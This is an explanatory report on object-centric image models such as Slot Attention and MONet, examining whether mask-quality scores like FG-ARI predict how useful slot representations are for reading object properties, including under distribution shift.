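# Does unsupervised segmentation quality predict how useful object representations are?

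## What does it mean for a model to recover objects, and how is that scored?

Object-centric learning trains a neural network to represent an image as a set of separate objects, without labels showing where the objects are. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which training changes step by step until some measured error is small. Most image networks turn a picture into one long vector (a list of numbers) or a fixed grid of vectors, one for each patch of the picture. These representations are called scene-centric because no part of them belongs to a particular object. An object-centric model instead produces a set of vectors called slots, each of which should describe one object. Each slot also has a mask, the region of the image that the slot represents.

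Researchers want slots for use in other tasks, called downstream tasks. In *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020) list visual reasoning, modelling structured environments, multi-agent settings and simulating interacting objects, and they expect a system that works with objects to need fewer examples and generalise better. In *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations*, Dittadi (2022) argues more generally that a network that has already extracted reusable patterns from a large body of data should make later tasks easier to learn, whether classification, planning or robotic manipulation. Dittadi adds that researchers still had a limited understanding of how useful object-centric representations are for downstream tasks.

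Most comparisons of object-centric models nevertheless score only the masks. The test set includes the true outline of every object, and the model whose masks best match these outlines ranks highest. *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery* (Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2026) follows earlier critics in calling this a poor proxy for the goals that motivate the models. The practical question is whether models with better masks also have slots that are more useful for downstream tasks. If so, developers can keep selecting models by their masks, which is quick; otherwise, much of the published ranking measures a skill that few users need for its own sake. The answer also bears on the idea of natural abstractions, the claim that different learners converge on the same concepts.

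*Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning* (Dittadi, Papa and colleagues, 2022) states two desiderata for object representations, and this report's question depends on the distinction between them. Under "object embodiment", the representation should contain information about where the object is and what part of the scene it occupies, which for unsupervised models means masks. Under "informativeness", it should contain information useful for downstream tasks, in any format. Singh and colleagues make nearly the same distinction with the words "where" and "what".

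In principle, a slot could have a perfect mask while its vector holds little about the object beyond what is needed to reconstruct its pixels. If a slot instead covers two objects, its mask is bad, but its vector may still record the colour and position of both.

### From an image to slots and masks

Slot Attention, designed by Locatello and colleagues, is widely used and fairly easy to follow. An ordinary image network, called the encoder, converts the picture into a grid of feature vectors. Each vector describes the image around one location and also encodes the location itself. The model then creates a fixed number of slots, for instance seven, and fills them with random numbers from one shared distribution, so no slot starts out reserved for a particular kind of object or place.

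Several rounds of grouping follow (three during training). In each round the model computes a similarity $M_{n,k}$ between the feature vector at location $n$ and slot $k$, and turns the similarities into shares:

$$A_{n,k} = \frac{e^{M_{n,k}}}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} e^{M_{n,l}}}$$

Here $K$ is the number of slots. Each location's shares add up to 1 across the slots, so if one slot takes 0.9, only 0.1 remains for all the others. The literature describes this as slots that "compete". A small network then updates each slot using the average of the feature vectors, weighted by that slot's shares. After the update, the slot resembles its region more closely and takes a larger share of it in the next round. *When Slots Compete* (2026) compares this to soft k-means clustering, a classical method that assigns points to the nearest of several centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats.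 In Slot Attention, the slots are the centres, and the model learns both the similarity measure and the update during training.

Grouping alone does not guarantee that the groups are objects. The pressure in that direction comes from the decoder, a network that turns slots back into pictures. It works on one slot at a time and outputs a full-sized image, with a colour $c_{i,k}$ and a mask value $m_{i,k}$ for every pixel $i$. The model rescales the mask values so that they add up to 1 at each pixel, and blends the pictures into one:

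$$\hat{x}_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} m_{i,k}\, c_{i,k}$$

When Slot Attention trains without labels, its only learning signal is the training error, which is the mean squared difference between this reconstruction and the original image. To score the segmentation, researchers assign each pixel to the slot with the largest mask value and compare the resulting regions with the true objects. The shares $A_{n,k}$ also form a rough set of masks, but Locatello and colleagues computed their main segmentation scores from the decoder's masks.

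A single slot could in principle describe an entire picture, so it is not obvious why low reconstruction error should require objects. Burgess, Matthey and colleagues (2019) tested this in *MONet* on rendered images of a room with one to three visible objects. They supplied ready-made masks, instead of learned ones, to the part of their model that encodes and redraws regions. One condition used a single mask covering the whole image, another used masks matching the real elements of the scene (floor, sky, two walls and the objects), and a control used masks that were correct for a different image. Reconstruction error was lowest with the matching masks, higher with the single mask, and highest with masks from the wrong image.

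Burgess and colleagues explain this by arguing that a network of limited size does better if it can draw one fairly simple thing in each of several passes than if it has to draw everything in one. Training to reduce error therefore favors object-like masks and can find them without labels. But the regions it finds are those that are easy to draw as a unit, which need not match a person's list of objects. MONet's learned masks joined wall and sky, and included parts of shadows with some objects. In one of five training runs on images of Tetris-like pieces, Slot Attention divided the image into stripes.

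Four models recur in the studies that measured both masks and usefulness:

- MONet produces masks one after another, each from the part of the image that earlier masks have left unexplained, and a shared network encodes every region into a slot.
- GENESIS, which Engelcke, Kosiorek and colleagues (2019), in *GENESIS*, built along similar lines, also learns how the parts of a scene depend on one another, so that it can generate new scenes.
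- SPACE, from Lin, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *SPACE*, lays a grid over the image, fits a box around at most one foreground object per cell, and divides the background into a few components of free shape.
- Slot Attention refines all its slots at the same time, as described above.

The training objectives of MONet, GENESIS and SPACE include terms besides reconstruction, mainly to keep the slot vectors close to a simple statistical distribution. None of the terms uses labels.

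These designs compute the mask at different stages, which affects how much an accurate mask reveals about the slot. In Slot Attention, the decoder computes the mask from the slot, so a slot with an accurate mask must hold at least the object's outline and position. In MONet, a separate network computes the mask before the slot exists, and the model uses that mask to blend its final image. An accurate mask is therefore weaker evidence about what a MONet slot contains, although one term of the loss trains the slot to reproduce the mask.

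### Scoring the masks

The most common score is the adjusted Rand index (ARI). It treats a segmentation as a grouping of pixels and checks, for every pair of pixels, whether the predicted and the true grouping agree on putting the two together. Working with pairs has a convenient consequence: nobody has to decide in advance which slot corresponds to which object. Let $a_i$ be the number of pixels in predicted group $i$, $b_j$ the number in true object $j$, $n_{ij}$ the number they have in common, and $n$ the total. The number of pairs among $m$ pixels is $\binom{m}{2} = m(m-1)/2$. Then

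$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\binom{n_{ij}}{2} - E}{\frac{1}{2}\left[\sum_i \binom{a_i}{2} + \sum_j \binom{b_j}{2}\right] - E}, \qquad E = \frac{\sum_i \binom{a_i}{2}\,\sum_j \binom{b_j}{2}}{\binom{n}{2}}$$

The first sum counts the pairs that both groupings place in the same group. $E$ is the number of such pairs expected by chance, given the group sizes. Identical groupings score 1, random ones score 0 on average, and scores can be negative.

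For example, eight object pixels split evenly between two objects form 28 pairs, 12 of which lie within a true object. A perfect prediction groups the same 12 pairs, so the numerator and denominator are equal and the score is 1. A prediction that merges the two objects groups all 28 pairs. It shares 12 of them with the truth, but chance alone would also give $28 \times 12 / 28 = 12$, so the score is 0. If a prediction assigns just one pixel to the wrong object, its groups have five and three pixels and contain 13 pairs, 9 of which are also pairs in the truth. Chance would give $13 \times 12 / 28 \approx 5.57$, so the score is $(9 - 5.57)/(12.5 - 5.57) \approx 0.495$. One wrong pixel roughly halves the score here, but it would hardly matter if each object had a thousand pixels.

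In practice nearly everyone in this field reports FG-ARI, the same index computed only over pixels that belong to true objects (the foreground). Many papers call it "ARI", including those by Locatello and colleagues and Dittadi and colleagues. They leave out the background because Slot Attention tends to spread a uniform background over all its slots. Locatello and colleagues consider this a harmless artefact, but it would greatly lower a score computed over the full image. The drawback of FG-ARI is that a mask can extend far into the background without lowering the score. *GENESIS-V2* (2021), which describes a successor to GENESIS, points out that when each image has only one foreground object, a model reaches the maximum FG-ARI by assigning all pixels to the same group.

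Engelcke and colleagues brought in a different score, segmentation covering (SC). For each true object, it takes the predicted mask with the largest overlap, where overlap means the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in either. SC averages these best overlaps with weights proportional to object size. The unweighted version is the mean segmentation covering:

$$\mathrm{mSC} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{R \in B}\ \max_{R' \in A} \frac{|R \cap R'|}{|R \cup R'|}$$

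where $B$ is the set of true objects and $A$ the set of predicted masks. The weighting can make a large difference. If a model finds a 90-pixel object perfectly and misses a 10-pixel object altogether, SC is about 0.9 and mSC about 0.5. Mean best overlap (mBO) is likewise the average over true objects of the overlap with the best-fitting mask, so it has the same form as mSC.

ARI can penalise over-segmentation, the splitting of one object between several slots. If the prediction cuts both four-pixel objects in half, the formula gives about 0.36, and for two equal objects with very many pixels the same cut gives 0.5. Engelcke and colleagues motivated SC with the claim that ARI does not penalise over-segmentation, and Dittadi and colleagues repeat it, but it is not true in general. FG-ARI does not penalise how the prediction treats the background.

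The eight-pixel example shows how differently the two families of score judge the same mistakes:

| Prediction | FG-ARI | mSC |
|---|---|---|
| Both objects exactly right | 1 | 1 |
| One pixel assigned to the other object | 0.495 | 0.775 |
| The two objects merged | 0 | 0.5 |
| Each object cut into halves | 0.36 | 0.5 |
| Objects separated, but each mask also takes in four background pixels | 1 | 0.5 |

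FG-ARI gives the last prediction a perfect score and the merged one zero, while mSC (or mBO) scores them equally. Under mSC and mBO, one predicted mask can be the best match for several objects, so the merged prediction still scores 0.5. Extra masks don't lower either score. *Learning Object-Centric Representations Based on Slots in Real World Scenarios* (2025), a study of video, reports FG-ARI together with an overlap score and matches predicted to true masks one to one. With one-to-one matching, the merged prediction's overlap score would fall to 0.25, because one of the two objects would have no mask.

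All of these scores take masks as their only input. Two models with identical masks get identical scores, whatever their slot vectors contain.

### What counts as useful

The studies largely use the same measure of usefulness. Researchers train the object-centric model without labels and then freeze it, so its encoder no longer changes. A second system then learns the downstream task using the frozen representation as input. This system may be a readout, a small network that predicts (say) the colour and shape of the object in each slot, or it may be an agent that chooses actions. Usefulness is the second system's performance on new data. If training on the downstream task could also change the encoder, it might repair a poor representation, and the result would then be a poor measure of what the model had learned on its own.

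The weakest of three claims about usefulness is that the representation contains the relevant information. A slot can fall short even of this, because it is a short vector and may lose information. But containing the information can't be the main reason to use slots, since the original image already contains everything a network could compute from it. A stronger claim is that the information is easy to extract, so that a small readout can recover it with few labelled examples. An encrypted photograph, for example, contains the whole scene but is useless to a small readout. Dittadi and colleagues draw this distinction when they describe scene-centric representations as holding the relevant information in a "less easily accessible" form.

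The strongest claim is that the representation improves behaviour, for example that an agent learns faster or a planner reaches its goal more often. Even if a readout easily recovers a property from the slots, behaviour may not improve, because the agent may not need that property or may combine the slots in a way that discards it.

Experiments with readouts test the two weaker claims together. Singh and colleagues note that any readout's score depends on both what a representation contains and how easily that type of readout can extract it. A low score can therefore mean that the information is missing or that the readout was too weak to extract it. Experimenters can try to tell these apart by repeating the test with larger readouts, since a higher score would show that the information was there.

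Engelcke and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in the paper that introduced GENESIS. They trained GENESIS and MONet on rendered towers of two to six blocks, then trained small classifiers on the representations. GENESIS had the better masks on every score they computed, with an FG-ARI of 0.73 against 0.63 and an mSC of 0.60 against 0.49. It also did better at predicting whether a tower would stand (64.0% against 59.6%, where guessing gives 50%), but worse at predicting the number of blocks (80.3% against 88.4%). This reversal is surprising because counting blocks looks like the task that should benefit most from well-separated blocks. Engelcke and colleagues conjecture that MONet's deterministic segmentation network helps it, but they did not test this. The comparison also can't show much about masks in general, since it covers only two models and they differ in many other respects.

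### Measuring the link across many models

Later studies therefore train many models, give each one a segmentation score and a usefulness score, and compute a correlation between the two. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the points lie to a straight line. For models with segmentation scores $x_i$ and usefulness scores $y_i$, whose averages are $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$, it is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \ \sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

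The Pearson correlation ranges from −1 for a perfect falling line to 1 for a perfect rising line, with 0 meaning no linear relation. The Spearman correlation applies the same formula to the ranks of the scores, so it measures only whether the two orderings agree. Suppose four models have FG-ARI values of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and their readouts reach accuracies of 50%, 52%, 55% and 95%. The Spearman correlation is 1 because both scores rank the models in the same order. The Pearson correlation is about 0.83 because most of the accuracy gain comes between the third and fourth models. The Spearman correlation is more relevant to someone who only wants to pick the best model from a list. Neither coefficient shows that better masks cause better performance.

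Both coefficients also depend heavily on which models are compared. Including failed training runs usually gives a high value, since a model that has learned nothing tends to do badly at everything, but good models can have very similar scores. On images of up to six simple solids, Locatello and colleagues report an FG-ARI of 98.8% for Slot Attention and 96.2% for MONet, varying by 0.3 and 0.6 points between training runs. If we computed a correlation only over models with such similar scores, we would learn little about what happens when masks are bad.

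The choice of score also matters. Dittadi and colleagues measured how segmentation scores correlate with each other on five datasets, using Spearman's coefficient across models and training runs. SC correlated significantly with FG-ARI on only two of the five datasets, and mSC on three. A model that ranks high on one score may therefore rank low on another, and a link between usefulness and FG-ARI may not hold for mSC or mBO.

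## Do models with better masks give more accurate readings of object properties?

Models with better masks do give more accurate readings of object properties on standard synthetic datasets, at least when the masks are scored by FG-ARI. Most of the evidence comes from Dittadi and colleagues, who trained 250 networks and tested whether those that separated objects better also allowed more accurate readouts of each object's properties, such as colour, shape, size and position.

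The study trained 200 object-centric networks, with ten runs each of MONet, GENESIS, Slot Attention and SPACE on each of five datasets. The ten runs differ in their random seed, which sets the network's initial weights, among other things. The other 50 networks are variational autoencoders (VAEs), in two versions with five seeds each on each dataset. A VAE compresses the entire image into one vector and learns to reconstruct the image from it, so the VAEs serve as a scene-centric comparison. Nobody had tested any of the four object-centric models on all five datasets before, so the team started with the settings from the original publications and adjusted them where a model did badly.

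CLEVR shows rendered cubes, spheres and cylinders on a grey background, and Multi-dSprites shows flat squares, ellipses and hearts that often overlap. Tetrominoes contains Tetris-like pieces, Shapestacks contains towers of blocks, and Objects Room contains a few solids in a coloured room. Objects Room has true masks but lacks the property labels, so the readout results cover the other four datasets.

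After freezing each network, Dittadi and colleagues trained readouts on its representations of 10,000 images and tested them on 2,000 others. The simplest readout is linear, meaning that each output is a weighted sum of the numbers in the slot. The others are small networks with one, two or three hidden layers of 256 units. A single readout serves all the slots of a model and predicts all the properties of an object at once. For categories such as shape, the score is accuracy. For numerical properties such as position, it is

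$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $y_i$ is the true value, $\hat{y}_i$ the prediction and $\bar{y}$ the average of the true values. Perfect predictions give 1, and a readout that always answers with the average gives 0.

In his thesis, Dittadi explains the choice of this task: if a readout can retrieve the properties efficiently, any other task that depends on them should also be solvable. The experiments described here do not test this assumption.

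### Deciding which slot belongs to which object

Slots come in no fixed order, so checking whether a readout got the cube's colour right requires first deciding which slot describes the cube. Dittadi and colleagues compute a loss (a measure of error) for every combination of object and slot, then choose the pairing with the lowest total loss. Each object gets a different slot, and spare slots stay unpaired.

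Suppose an image contains a red cube and a blue ball, and the model has three slots. The readout makes one prediction per slot, and comparing each prediction with each object gives these losses:

| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Blue ball | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.8 |

Both objects fit slot 1 best. If the cube takes it, the ball has to make do with slot 2, and the total is 0.2 + 1.1 = 1.3. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds something better:

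1. Add a third row of zeros, meaning "no object", so that there are as many rows as slots.
2. Subtract from each row its smallest entry. The cube's row becomes 0, 0.1, 1.3 and the ball's row 0, 0.7, 1.4. A zero now marks the best slot for each object, but both of these zeros are in the column of slot 1.
3. Find the smallest extra loss at which one of the two objects could move to another slot, which is 0.1 (the cube moving to slot 2). Subtract it from both object rows and add it to the column of slot 1. The three rows are now 0, 0, 1.2 for the cube, 0, 0.6, 1.3 for the ball, and 0.1, 0, 0 for "no object".
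4. Choose one zero per row so that no two share a column. The only way to do this gives the cube slot 2, the ball slot 1, and leaves slot 3 without an object.

Adding a number to a whole row or column changes the total of every complete pairing by the same amount, so it doesn't change which pairing has the lowest total loss. That pairing's original loss is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. With two objects, one could check all six pairings, but with six objects and seven slots there are 5,040.

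The same procedure runs during the readout's training. The readout's initial predictions are arbitrary, so the first pairings are fairly arbitrary too. The hope is that the pairings improve as the predictions do.

This version is called loss matching. The alternative, mask matching, fills the table with the cosine similarity between each slot's mask and each object's true mask, which is 1 for identical masks and 0 for masks that share no pixels. The algorithm then finds the pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose the similarities to slots 1, 2 and 3 are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 for the cube and 0.5, 0.7 and 0.2 for the ball. Mask matching pairs the cube with slot 1 and the ball with slot 2. The readout's loss is then 1.3, which loss matching avoided. For a given readout, mask matching can never give a lower loss than loss matching, because loss matching picks the pairing with the lowest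 total loss.

Both matching methods bias the property score. Loss matching raises it by using the correct answers to decide which prediction to compare with which object. Mask matching makes it depend on the masks. If a model's masks combine fragments of several objects, the pairing becomes unstable and the readout trains on labels that belong to the wrong objects. Its accuracy then drops even if the slots contain the right information. Poor masks therefore lower both the FG-ARI and the readout's score, which strengthens the correlation between them but isn't evidence about the slot vectors.

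*Inductive Biases for Object-Centric Representations in the Presence of Complex Textures* (Papa, Winther and Dittadi, 2022) compared loss matching with mask matching on the same networks. Readouts from MONet, whose masks were poor on these images, were significantly better with loss matching, especially for numerical properties. The choice made little difference for Slot Attention, whose masks were better. Dittadi and colleagues likewise found that correlations between FG-ARI and readout accuracy tend to be stronger under mask matching. They use loss matching for their main results, and we should give those results more weight.

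### FG-ARI predicts readout performance better than the other scores

Even a linear readout could predict the properties accurately for most combinations of object-centric model and dataset. Dittadi and colleagues computed Spearman correlations between segmentation metrics and readout performance for each dataset, across models and random seeds. FG-ARI correlated strongly with readout performance for every property on all four datasets. For SC and mSC, the correlation depended on the dataset.

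Lower reconstruction error, which can be measured without labels, also correlated significantly with better readout performance on every dataset, though usually less strongly than FG-ARI did. However, with 40 object-centric networks per dataset, a Spearman correlation of only about 0.31 is significant at the usual 5% level. The test also treats the networks as independent, although they come from only four architectures, and pooling these may inflate the coefficients.

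FG-ARI, SC and mSC all compare the same masks with the same true objects, but they penalise different mistakes, which is a likely reason FG-ARI does so much better. In the eight-pixel example, mSC penalised merged objects and masks that spill into the background equally, while FG-ARI penalised only the merging. Merging is bound to hurt a property readout, because a merged slot gives one prediction, which the Hungarian algorithm can pair with only one of the two objects. The other object is left with a slot that describes something else. A slot whose mask includes some extra background can still hold the right colour, shape and position. If this explanation is right, FG-ARI's advantage partly reflects the task, and a task that required exact outlines might favour a different score.

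Some of the correlation is also nearly automatic, because an accurate Slot Attention mask requires the slot to hold the object's position. It is less obvious that good masks should go with good readings of colour or material, so the correlation between FG-ARI and performance on those properties is more informative.

Larger readouts also tended to strengthen the correlation with FG-ARI. If the slots of models that segment badly held all the information about an object, but in a form that is hard to decode, a larger readout should recover more of it and help these models catch up. Since the correlation grew stronger instead, it seems more likely that some of the information is missing or mixed with that of other objects. This is weak evidence, because a rank correlation can stay the same or even rise while the gaps between models shrink.

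Dittadi and colleagues draw a practical rule from these results. Someone who has trained several object-centric models and has true masks for a validation set should select the model with the highest FG-ARI; without masks, they can fall back on reconstruction error. The fallback works because the two scores agree closely on these datasets: models that reconstruct images more accurately also tend to have a higher FG-ARI on all five. (Reconstruction error correlates significantly with mSC only on Multi-dSprites, Objects Room and CLEVR, and with SC only on the first two.)

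The rule is most useful to a developer who has masks but doesn't yet know the downstream task. Anyone with property labels for 10,000 images could train a small readout on each candidate model and measure its performance directly, which takes little compute compared with training the models.

### Readings from a single vector

Dittadi and colleagues trained VAEs to test whether a model must separate objects to support accurate readouts of their properties. Each VAE's single vector is about as long as all the slots of an object-centric model combined. FG-ARI can't rank a VAE, because a VAE has no masks. But if VAE representations supported equally good readouts, separating objects would be unnecessary for this purpose, however well FG-ARI ranks the models that do separate them.

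For these networks, the readout receives the whole vector and has to output the properties of all objects at once. Its output is then split into one piece per object, and the pieces have to be matched with the true objects. One option is loss matching, as before. The other is to sort the true objects by their properties in a fixed order and require the first piece to describe the first object, and so on.

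With both options, a readout can score well without using the image. Suppose an image contains two objects, each red or blue with equal probability, and the readout always outputs one "red" and one "blue". With loss matching, both answers are right when the colours differ, and one is right when they are the same, so the average accuracy is 75%. Sorting blue objects before red ones also gives 75%. A readout that is applied to each slot separately and doesn't use its input gives the same answer for every slot, so its accuracy is 50%. In this example, a score of 75% would therefore be evidence that slots encode colour, but not that a VAE does.

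To account for this, the study compares every score with the best result a constant output can achieve. For slots, the constant is the average value or the most common category. For VAEs, an optimiser searches for the best constant from ten random starting points.

VAE readouts generally scored lower than slot readouts, though not always by much. They predicted colour and size in CLEVR and colour in Tetrominoes fairly well, and significantly better than the constant baseline. In many of the other cases where VAEs seemed to do well, the constant baseline also scored high: scale in Multi-dSprites, colour in Shapestacks, and horizontal and vertical position in CLEVR, Multi-dSprites and Tetrominoes. Dittadi and colleagues conclude that the information is present in the VAE vectors but "less explicit and less easily usable".

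The first half of this conclusion is well supported. Some of the scores are clearly above the constant, and the decoder can redraw the scene from the vector alone, so the vector must hold at least what is visible in the redrawn image. The second half is harder to assess. If it were true, larger readouts should do better, but performance often did not improve significantly with up to three hidden layers. Three layers or 10,000 images may still be too few. The slot readout also has an advantage that has little to do with the quality of the representation. It applies the same weights to every slot, so an image with six objects gives it six training examples, while the VAE readout gets one large and complicated example.

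Dittadi similarly writes in the thesis that the comparison is "arguably still not entirely fair", because predicting the properties of a set of objects is a task "in some sense meant for object-centric models". On the other hand, the VAEs in the study are relatively large networks. Dittadi adds that VAEs are easier to train, whereas object-centric models are sensitive to their settings and random seeds and can become much less useful when a run fails to segment the scene sensibly. The comparison still shows that a readout can recover some object properties fairly well from a model that has never produced a mask.

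### Objects with complex textures

The objects in all five datasets are fairly plain, which may be why reconstruction error tracks usefulness. To redraw a single-coloured cube accurately, a model needs little more than its shape, position, size and colour, which are also the properties the readout has to predict. If the cube had an intricate pattern, most of the reconstruction error could come from the pattern.

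Papa and colleagues tested this on CLEVR and Multi-dSprites. They used neural style transfer, a technique that redraws one image in the style of another, to give each scene the look of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. They then used the true masks to restore the plain background, so that only the objects kept the new texture. This makes the images harder while preserving the exact masks and property labels. They trained many versions of MONet and Slot Attention on these images, and had the readouts predict only properties that the style transfer had left unchanged.

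With the settings from the literature, MONet had a much lower reconstruction error than Slot Attention but a significantly lower FG-ARI. Its masks grouped pixels by colour, so one slot might contain the dark blue flecks of three different objects. Papa and colleagues call this hyper-segmentation, to distinguish it from over-segmentation, in which no slot mixes objects. Slot Attention blurred the textures and mostly kept different objects in separate slots, although it sometimes split an object between slots.

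MONet can reconstruct an image well from slots that contain little information about objects because it has a separate mask network. On textured images, that network did nearly all of the reconstruction by dividing the picture into patches of similar colour, and the slots supplied only a plain colour for each patch. Together, the patches closely resemble the original. But a readout given one of these slots receives the colour of some scattered flecks and little information about an object's shape.

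The readouts confirmed this. MONet did consistently worse than Slot Attention at property prediction, and its representations failed to capture some properties. Across all the networks trained on each dataset, FG-ARI still correlated strongly with readout performance on every property, while reconstruction error correlated much more weakly. Since the study covers only two architectures, much of the correlation with FG-ARI may come from the difference between the two.

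A search over 36 configurations of MONet, which varied the weights of the loss terms among other settings, raised FG-ARI somewhat but made the images blurrier and didn't eliminate the hyper-segmentation. Representing each slot with more numbers lowered MONet's reconstruction error but made it separate objects less well. For Slot Attention, a much deeper encoder and decoder improved both reconstruction and segmentation. So better reconstruction can go with better or worse segmentation, depending on the model. Papa and colleagues attribute the difference to Slot Attention's use of one module for both the shape and the appearance of an object. This is plausible given how MONet failed, but the two models differ in other ways, and the experiments don't isolate the effect of this one.

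The result on reconstruction error also depends on the choice of properties. Papa and colleagues point out that the properties in their test have little to do with texture, so a model can blur the texture without losing information needed for the readout. Reconstruction error would probably have been more closely related to accuracy on a task that depended on texture, such as telling wood from marble.

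Reconstruction error was supposed to replace FG-ARI for model selection when there are no true masks. But images without masks are typically photographs, and reconstruction error is least reliable on them because they are full of textures.

### Newer encoders and more realistic images

Dittadi and colleagues list several limits of their study. All the images are synthetic, and property prediction is the only downstream task. All four object-centric models are autoencoders that learn by reconstructing the image as a blend of components. The properties are also independent, both within and between objects, so knowing an object's colour doesn't help predict its shape. In photographs, properties are usually correlated, so a readout that recognises a banana can predict that it is yellow. It may then score well on colour even if the slot contains very little information about colour, which could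 weaken the link between mask quality and the accuracy of the readings.

More recent studies use pretrained encoders and more realistic images, but they compare only a few methods, whereas Dittadi and colleagues compared 40 networks per dataset. The clearest figures come from *Learning Object-Centric Representations Based on Slots in Real World Scenarios*, which compares four slot models on MOVi-E, a collection of synthetic videos of scanned everyday objects. SLATE and SLATE+ use transformer decoders, while LSD and SlotAdapt, the study's own model, use diffusion decoders, which produce an image by gradually removing noise. A small network then predicts each object's position and category from the slots.

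| Model | FG-ARI (%) | mBO (%) | Position error | Category accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLATE+ | 45.25 | 22.17 | 2.15 | 38.00 |
| SLATE | 46.06 | 30.17 | 2.09 | 38.93 |
| LSD | 52.17 | 38.96 | 1.85 | 42.96 |
| SlotAdapt | 56.45 | 43.38 | 1.77 | 43.92 |

All four columns rank the models in the same order. This agrees with the earlier result and extends it to mBO, although the closely related mSC gave inconsistent results before. But the agreement could be accidental, since two unrelated scores would still rank four models identically once in 24 cases. Similar gains in mBO also come with different gains in category accuracy. From SLATE+ to SLATE, mBO rises by 8 points and accuracy by less than 1, while from SLATE to LSD, mBO rises by nearly 9 points and accuracy by 4.

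*Improved Object-Centric Diffusion Learning with Registers and Contrastive Alignment* (2026) tests another slot model, CODA, on the MOVi datasets with a separate readout for each property. CODA clearly beats all the models it is compared with on category and position, but not on 3D bounding boxes, which describe an object's place and extent in space. The paper suggests that DINOv2, the pretrained image network that supplies CODA's features, may lack the fine geometric detail needed for this property. If so, better masks would not help, because the slots would still be built from features without that detail. The paper also uses mask matching, so some of CODA's lead may come from more reliable pairing of slots with objects rather than from better slot vectors.

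Results from different papers can't be combined to get more data points because their tests are too different. *QASA* (2026), which introduces a slot model that adapts the number of slots to the image, notes that many papers skip property prediction or compare against a single baseline, and that encoders and scores vary from paper to paper. For its own comparison, it retrained four earlier methods (DINOSAUR, SPOT, AdaSlot and MetaSlot) under one protocol on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. The readouts, one linear and one with a single hidden layer, predict each object's category and the coordinates of its centre. Applying a shared protocol like this to many training runs of each method would allow the original correlation analysis to be repeated on photographs.

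## Does the link survive when the test data change?

The strong correlation between FG-ARI and readout accuracy was measured on test images of the same kind as the training images. In practice, a model will also have to process images with unfamiliar objects or different framing. Researchers call such a difference between training and test data a distribution shift. Slots should help because, if each slot describes only its own object, an unfamiliar object should degrade only one slot.

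Dittadi and colleagues tested this on the same 200 object-centric networks, trained only on the original images. After many of the changes, the masks stayed accurate while the readings of object properties got much worse. These experiments compare each network with itself before and after a change. The team computed its correlations only on the original images, so the results don't show whether the network with the best masks still gives the best readings after a change. Two later studies provide some evidence on that. One moves slot models to new datasets, and the other replaces one source of masks with a better one.

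### Changes to one object and to the whole scene

A new colour, shape or texture affects a single object, while occlusion, cropping and extra objects affect the whole scene.

| Change | What the test images look like | Usual effect on FG-ARI |
|---|---|---|
| New colour | One object has a random shift in brightness, contrast, saturation and hue | Little or none |
| New shape | A triangle, a shape absent from training, appears in Multi-dSprites | Little or none |
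| New texture | One object has the style of Hokusai's *The Great Wave off Kanagawa* | Moderate drop in some cases |
| Occlusion | A grey square, 40% as wide and high as the image, hides part of the scene | Slight drop |
| Cropping | The central two-thirds of the width and height fill the whole image | Often a large drop |
| More objects | CLEVR scenes contain more objects than in training, where the maximum was six | Slight drop |

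The readouts leave out any property that a change makes meaningless. They don't predict colour or material after a change of colour or texture, and they don't predict the shape of the triangle. The scores therefore cover only properties that a readout could reasonably get right, such as the size and position of a recoloured cube.

Dittadi and colleagues ran two tests for every change, keeping the encoder frozen in both. In the first, they trained the readout on original images, as before, and scored it on changed ones. In the second, they trained a new readout on changed images. Comparing the two should help explain why readings fail. If the slots still hold the right information in an unfamiliar form, a new readout can learn that form, but if the information is missing, retraining can't recover it.

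### Accurate masks with wrong readings

Giving one object a new colour or shape rarely affected FG-ARI, except for Slot Attention on Tetrominoes. SC and mSC followed similar but weaker trends. Readouts trained on the original images did nearly as well as before on the unaltered objects, but often did significantly worse on the altered one.

The properties of unaltered objects can be read well from their slots, which supports the claim that slots keep objects apart. But a stable FG-ARI is poor evidence about what the altered object's slot contains. A mask only has to show which pixels belong together, and an unfamiliar object may stand out from its surroundings as clearly as a familiar one. To describe the object, the encoder also has to relate it to the shapes, sizes and colours in its training images, which is hard for a cube covered in painted waves.

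Reconstructions of the changed images are further evidence of this. In many cases, a new colour or texture raised the reconstruction error a lot but lowered FG-ARI only a little. Dittadi and colleagues conclude that the networks can still separate the objects but fail to reconstruct features that were absent from training.

However, FG-ARI isn't very sensitive to errors on a single object. Suppose an image has six objects of equal size and the network segments five of them perfectly. If it cuts the sixth in half, FG-ARI is still about 0.95, and if it merges the sixth with a neighbour, FG-ARI is about 0.82. The published scores cover all the objects in an image together, so the altered object's own mask may be worse than they suggest, which could explain part of the gap between masks and readings. Scoring that mask separately would show how much of the gap it explains.

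Retraining the readouts brought no significant improvement. Dittadi and colleagues take this as a sign that the shift damages the representation as well as the readout. For changes to a single object, their procedure barely supports this conclusion. According to an appendix, they excluded altered objects from readout training, even when training on changed images, because the slots of those objects may be inaccurate. A retrained readout therefore never learned from the slot of an altered object. The slot could still encode the object's properties in a form that the readout had no chance to learn.

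Retraining the readout is a better test when the whole scene changes, because the readout then trains on all the objects. In these tests, its predictions generally got worse, by about as much as they did for a single altered object. Retraining improved them slightly but did not restore them to their original level.

Some of the initial loss may not come from bad slots. Cropping magnifies the picture by half, so a small cube may look like a large one, and a readout trained on uncropped images could misjudge its size even from an accurate slot. A retrained readout can learn the new scale, but no readout can recover what the grey square hides in the occlusion test. Dittadi and colleagues limited this problem by drawing five random positions for the square and using the one that hid the least of the objects. Since retraining still recovered little of the loss across these changes, the slots themselves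 had probably become worse.

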